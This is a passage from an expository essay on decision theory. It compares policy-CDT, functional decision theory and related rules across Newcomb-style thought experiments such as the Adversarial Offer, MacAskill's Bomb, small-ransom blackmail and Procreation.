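which simplifies to *s* > 0.001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the gain is $979,000 and the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.00102.

The threshold is only one in a thousand, but Greene doubts that anyone could say what credence a person with no evidence should have about the date. He adds that *s* and the threshold vary with details that ought not to matter. Suppose the agent considers 100,000 days equally likely and the prediction happens on the 50th. Then *s* is about 0.0005, and she takes both boxes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 0.1. Yet in both cases, anyone who adopts a one-boxing rule before the prediction ends up richer than a two-boxer.

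The Adversarial Offer sets a far higher bar. If the buyer is located before the seller's prediction, a strategy of buying a box loses $0.25 on average. If he is located after it, buying the more promising box is worth at least $0.50. Declining is therefore the better strategy only if

*s* × $0.25 > (1 − *s*) × $0.50,

that is, only if *s* is above two-thirds. A buyer whose prior credence is 50% would take one box in Newcomb's problem but still lose money to the seller.

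### A policy version of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the name "policy-CDT" for the version of CDT that avoids the sure loss in the Opt-Out case. The agent follows the policy that CDT would have recommended she commit to at some time before the scenario's first decision. Policy-CDT resembles the rule that CDT would recommend adopting, except that the agent follows the policy without ever having adopted it. It also resembles the philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory.

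Policy-CDT never recommends paying to opt out, but it sometimes recommends buying one of the boxes. If the buyer's first decision comes on Monday, after the seller has filled the boxes, CDT would choose the policy of refusing the opt-out and buying a box. He then avoids the sure loss but loses $0.25 on average, like the resolute buyer who learns the rules too late. In the original offer he makes only one decision, so policy-CDT gives the same advice as CDT and he again loses $0.25 on average.

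The peppermint case shows that policy-CDT's recommendation can depend on when a scenario begins. Because the woman decides about the peppermint on Thursday, before Friday's brain scan, policy-CDT has her take one box on Saturday instead of two. This holds even if on Thursday she thinks she is very unlikely to face a predictor. If she gives it one chance in a thousand, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxing policy is still worth 0.001 × $979,000 = $979 more to her on Thursday than a two-boxing policy.

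In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates *separability*, because what an agent should do now depends on choices she faced in the past or might have faced. A causal decision theorist may find it unacceptable that a peppermint should be worth nearly a million dollars. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer would also avoid his expected loss if he chose whether to eat a peppermint before the seller made her prediction. Everyone has made some trivial choice earlier in life, so one could always start the scenario at a person's first decision. The peppermint would then make no difference, but policy-CDT would become Gauthier's rule with *t*₀ fixed in early childhood.

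Another difficulty arises when two people share the decisions. Suppose the buyer's wife again makes Monday's decision about their shared money, but both of them follow policy-CDT. Each makes only one decision, so the husband's policy is to buy a box, and his wife, who foresees this, pays $0.20 to stop him, which brings back the sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear how policy-CDT should handle the case. Meacham sketches an extension of his own theory that might help, which ranks strategies that assign acts to every possible agent. The extension assumes that a single set of ur-priors is correct for everyone.

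### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory does without dates. Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She should ask which output of this function would have the best results. For each act she proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose that the function returns this act.
2. Adjust everything that depends on its output, including her own behaviour and any prediction made by working out the same function.
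3. Hold everything else fixed, and calculate the expected utility.

She then performs the act with the highest total. In the notation used for CDT and EDT, the value of an act *a* is Σ *cr*(*w* : my function returns *a*) × *u*(*w*).

*Functional Decision Theory* calls the relation in step 2 *subjunctive dependence* and illustrates it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither influences the other. Similarly, an agent who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect psychological twin reasons in the same way as her twin, so she compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of her in mind, so she takes one box for the same reason.

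The condition that causes cancer does not model anyone's reasoning, so the agent holds it fixed and smokes. To support this distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments: to take only one box, offered before the prediction, and to give up smoking, offered before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, so the two cases differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standard.

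In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who follows the theory expects to lose $0.25 if his function returns "buy box 1" or "buy box 2", so he declines and has no reason to pay for the opt-out. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the version of the theory that Ben Levinstein and Soares published in 2020 the same way.

But this assumes that the seller models the buyer's reasoning. She might instead reach 75% accuracy from statistics, such as the age and occupation of people who choose each box. The buyer would then hold her prediction fixed, as the theory does with the medical condition, find that one box looks worth at least $0.50 more than its price, and buy it. One reader of Schwarz's essay on the theory made the general point that its advice depends on how a predictor works, not just on how often she is right. EDT declines to buy in either case, so the theory gives up some of EDT's protection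 in return for better advice about smoking.

The philosopher William MacAskill finds the distinction arbitrary. He describes a series of cases in which a brute physical cause gradually comes to resemble a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, an online post that quotes and answers his objections, replies that tiny changes can matter in any theory, as when a predictor's accuracy falls just below the level at which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. That is true, but at that level the two options are worth almost the same. In MacAskill's series, the switch could change the value the agent places on one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the prediction is as reliable as before.

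### Supposing the impossible

If an agent's function returns "take one box", then the claim that it returns "take both boxes" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. Under the theory, she must still suppose that it is true and work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide a general method for doing this, and Schwarz says they flag finding one as the main open question for the theory.

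Schwarz explains why the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function returned "take both boxes", the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. The agent's credences under such a supposition may not even obey the laws of probability, because she would still be certain of basic arithmetic that rules the supposition out. He therefore doubts the claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on preferences, carries over easily to functional decision theory.

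It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that her function gives a different answer in one problem. If she also supposes that it gives different answers in similar problems, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

A reader illustrated the difficulty with an aircraft that has three identical autopilots and follows the majority. Each autopilot issues a stream of nearly identical commands. If an autopilot supposes that its function had always returned a different command, the supposition conflicts with its instrument readings, and the reader thought the plane would crash. Schwarz disagreed because people can reason about what would be true if something they know were false.

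The example led Schwarz, who defends CDT, to a case that is harder for CDT to handle. Three human pilots with the same data vote on whether to continue or divert, and they should divert only if one of them has become unreliable. A pilot's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which would mean that something is wrong with one of them. CDT therefore seems to tell all three to vote for diverting, even when all of them are reliable. Schwarz called this perplexing and conceded that the case looks like a relatively realistic version of Newcomb's problem.

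Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT asks for impossible suppositions as well, because it has the agent imagine a different act while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a follower of CDT who considers taking one box can also imagine that her function returns one-boxing. He suggests that functional decision theory could avoid impossible suppositions too, by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who would choose a certain act. Such people could exist, so the supposition is at least coherent, but defenders of the theory would still have to explain how it bears on what a predictor did.

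MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative". *Defending Functional Decision Theory* answers that the foreign machine has to work out the ordinary sum in either case, so the two outputs depend on a shared part of the computation. A commenter asked why one could not equally say that the ordinary calculator depends on the foreign one. Another replied that the direction is irrelevant and only the lack of independence between the outputs matters. But a gene and the desire to smoke are not independent either, so if dependence meant only that, functional decision theory would lose its reason for letting Susan smoke.

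### Changing the agent's beliefs instead

Cooper and colleagues try to reach the policy that was best in advance while keeping CDT and without supposing anything impossible. They change the agent's beliefs about who she is. If she might be a simulation inside the predictor, her act might cause the prediction. Under functional decision theory, she reasons as if she settled the prediction and her own act together, whereas in their approach she settles one or the other but does not know which.

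If a predictor is only 75% accurate, the agent can imagine that he tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes one box; if it lands heads, he fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about what her credence that she is the simulation should be, as they do about *Sleeping Beauty*. One method gives 1/4 and another gives 1/3. With a credence of 1/3, one-boxing has an expected gain of 1/3 × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of 2/3 × $1,000, so CDT recommends it by about $332,667. One-boxing was also the best policy in advance, with an expected value of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing.

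The approach extends to some complicated cases. In one, a woman faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who decides twice, and the twin's chance of cooperating each time is a cubic function of her own chance of cooperating. She can picture the twin as running three simulations of her for each decision and following the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulations and one real woman, so her credence that she is real should be 1/7.

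Cooper and colleagues prove that the policies CDT permits with such beliefs include the best one, but CDT may permit worse policies as well. The approach also requires that the predictor's behaviour vary continuously with the agent's policy. They describe cases where it jumps and no reasonable theory of such beliefs works. They call a policy "best in advance" if it is best when the policy counts as evidence about the prediction. Someone who thinks only effects matter would rank policies differently, so she cannot conclude from these results alone that one-boxing was the policy to aim for.

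### How the five rules compare

The table assumes that constrained maximisation and resolute choice rank plans by their effects. As before, *s* is the prior credence that the agent is located before the prediction.

| Rule | One box without forewarning? | Smokes? | Declines the Adversarial Offer? | Refuses both offers in the Opt-Out case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximisation | If *t*₀ precedes the prediction | Yes | If *t*₀ precedes the prediction | If *t*₀ precedes the prediction |
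| Resolute choice | No | Yes | Only after an earlier resolution | Only after a resolution made before the prediction |
| Cohesive, causal | If *s* > 0.001 | Yes | Only if *s* > 2/3 | Only if *s* > 2/3 |
| Cohesive, evidential | Yes | No, unless the tickle defence works | Yes | Yes |
| Policy-CDT | Only if an earlier decision preceded the prediction | Yes | No, with the same exception | Refuses the opt-out but may buy a box |
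| Functional decision theory | If the predictor models her reasoning | Yes | If the seller models his reasoning | If the seller models his reasoning |

None of the rules passes every test unconditionally. The case for calling them self-endorsing is also less secure than it may seem, because constrained maximisation, resolute choice, policy-CDT and the first cohesive formula all depend on something other than the agent's present situation, usually the past, and so fall outside Meacham's definition. Meacham says that his rules are appropriately self-recommending, but warns that only the second formula meets the definition.

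The result follows almost automatically from that formula, because a follower always carries out the top-ranked strategy. She could still come to prefer another strategy if she changed her mind about what her ur-priors were. Pettigrew's example of the theory that permits everything shows that success this easy is weak evidence for a theory.

*Functional Decision Theory* claims that agents who follow the theory need no binding commitments because they can adopt the best predisposition on the spot. If that is right, they have nothing to gain by switching rules. But nobody can prove this until someone specifies how to suppose that the decision function returns a different output, because the ranking of strategies depends on how this is done.

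### The Bomb

Rules of this kind can tell an agent to do what she can see is worse for her. MacAskill's case against functional decision theory is a vivid example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice cannot set an example or affect her reputation.

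Functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the agent's function returns "left", the simulation almost certainly took the left box too, in which case there is no bomb. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the figure that *Defending Functional Decision Theory* uses, the left box has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, while the right box costs $100. The right box would be better only if she valued her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

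MacAskill thinks taking the left box is plainly wrong, because the agent can see the bomb in it. The post compares her to Parfit's stranded driver, who could also object, once home, that paying would gain him nothing. But a driver who would refuse to pay for that reason never gets home. People who would take the left box save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. On this view, someone who burns made an excellent bet and lost, and it is a mistake to judge the bet by that one case.

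The comparison with a bet does not completely answer the critic, because a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it, while this agent can still pay $100 and live. A critic can accept that it was good to be the sort of person who takes the left box and still hold that nobody should knowingly choose an act that makes things worse. A success-first theorist will answer that people who live by this principle do worse, and that even CDT would recommend giving it up in advance to an agent who could influence the prediction.

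A reader of the post asked whether the predictor had simulated the agent's response to the note or what she would do without one. If the simulation didn't include the note, it computed the function's output for a different input. Taking the right box after reading the note would then imply nothing about what the simulation did, so functional decision theory would allow the agent to take that box and live.

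The case is much less of a problem for some of the other rules. A resolute agent who made no earlier plan pays the $100. So does a follower of policy-CDT, because the predictor acted before her first decision. She also pays under Gauthier's restricted rule, since burning would leave her worse off than if she had never had the plan. Under the causal version of cohesive decision theory, whether she pays again depends on *s*. If she is located after the prediction and gives the bomb a prior chance of one-half, taking the left box despite the note is the better strategy only if *s* is above about 0.9998. But the features that lead these agents to avoid the bomb also cost them the million in some versions of Newcomb's problem, for instance when the prediction was made before they were born.

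### Small ransoms and miserable fathers

Schwarz makes the same complaint about his less exotic case, in which a blackmailer's victim can escape ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows she will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that she has already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

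One reader objected that the theory will recommend paying if the demand is small enough. Suppose ruin would cost her $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens her only if he expects her to pay, except that with probability *f* he threatens her regardless. Being someone who refuses has an expected cost of *f* × $100,000, while being someone who pays costs the amount demanded. If *f* is 1%, she should pay any demand below $1,000. Schwarz accepted the point but noted that if *f* is below one in 100,000, the theory still tells her to accept ruin to save a dollar.

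His case *Procreation* is meant to show that followers of functional decision theory can also do worse overall. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. So if he follows the theory too, he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his place would remain childless and happy.

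*Defending Functional Decision Theory* assigns numbers to the case. A childless life is worth 1,000,000, a life with children is worth 100,000, and the father's choice matches the son's 99% of the time. Having children has an expected value of 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000, and remaining childless has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The post objects that the comparison with CDT is unfair because the father follows functional decision theory in both cases, so only the son who also follows it puts his existence at risk by his choice. If each father instead used the same decision procedure as his son, followers of CDT would hardly ever be born.

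The reader who raised the point about small demands also argued that *Procreation* was impossible as described, since the father's own existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice. A commenter on the post questioned the fairer version. The son already exists, so it is not obvious that he should count never having been born as a loss he could still avoid. Functional decision theory has him count it, but a causal decision theorist will object that his choice can't affect whether he was born, any more than it could remove a bomb he can already see.
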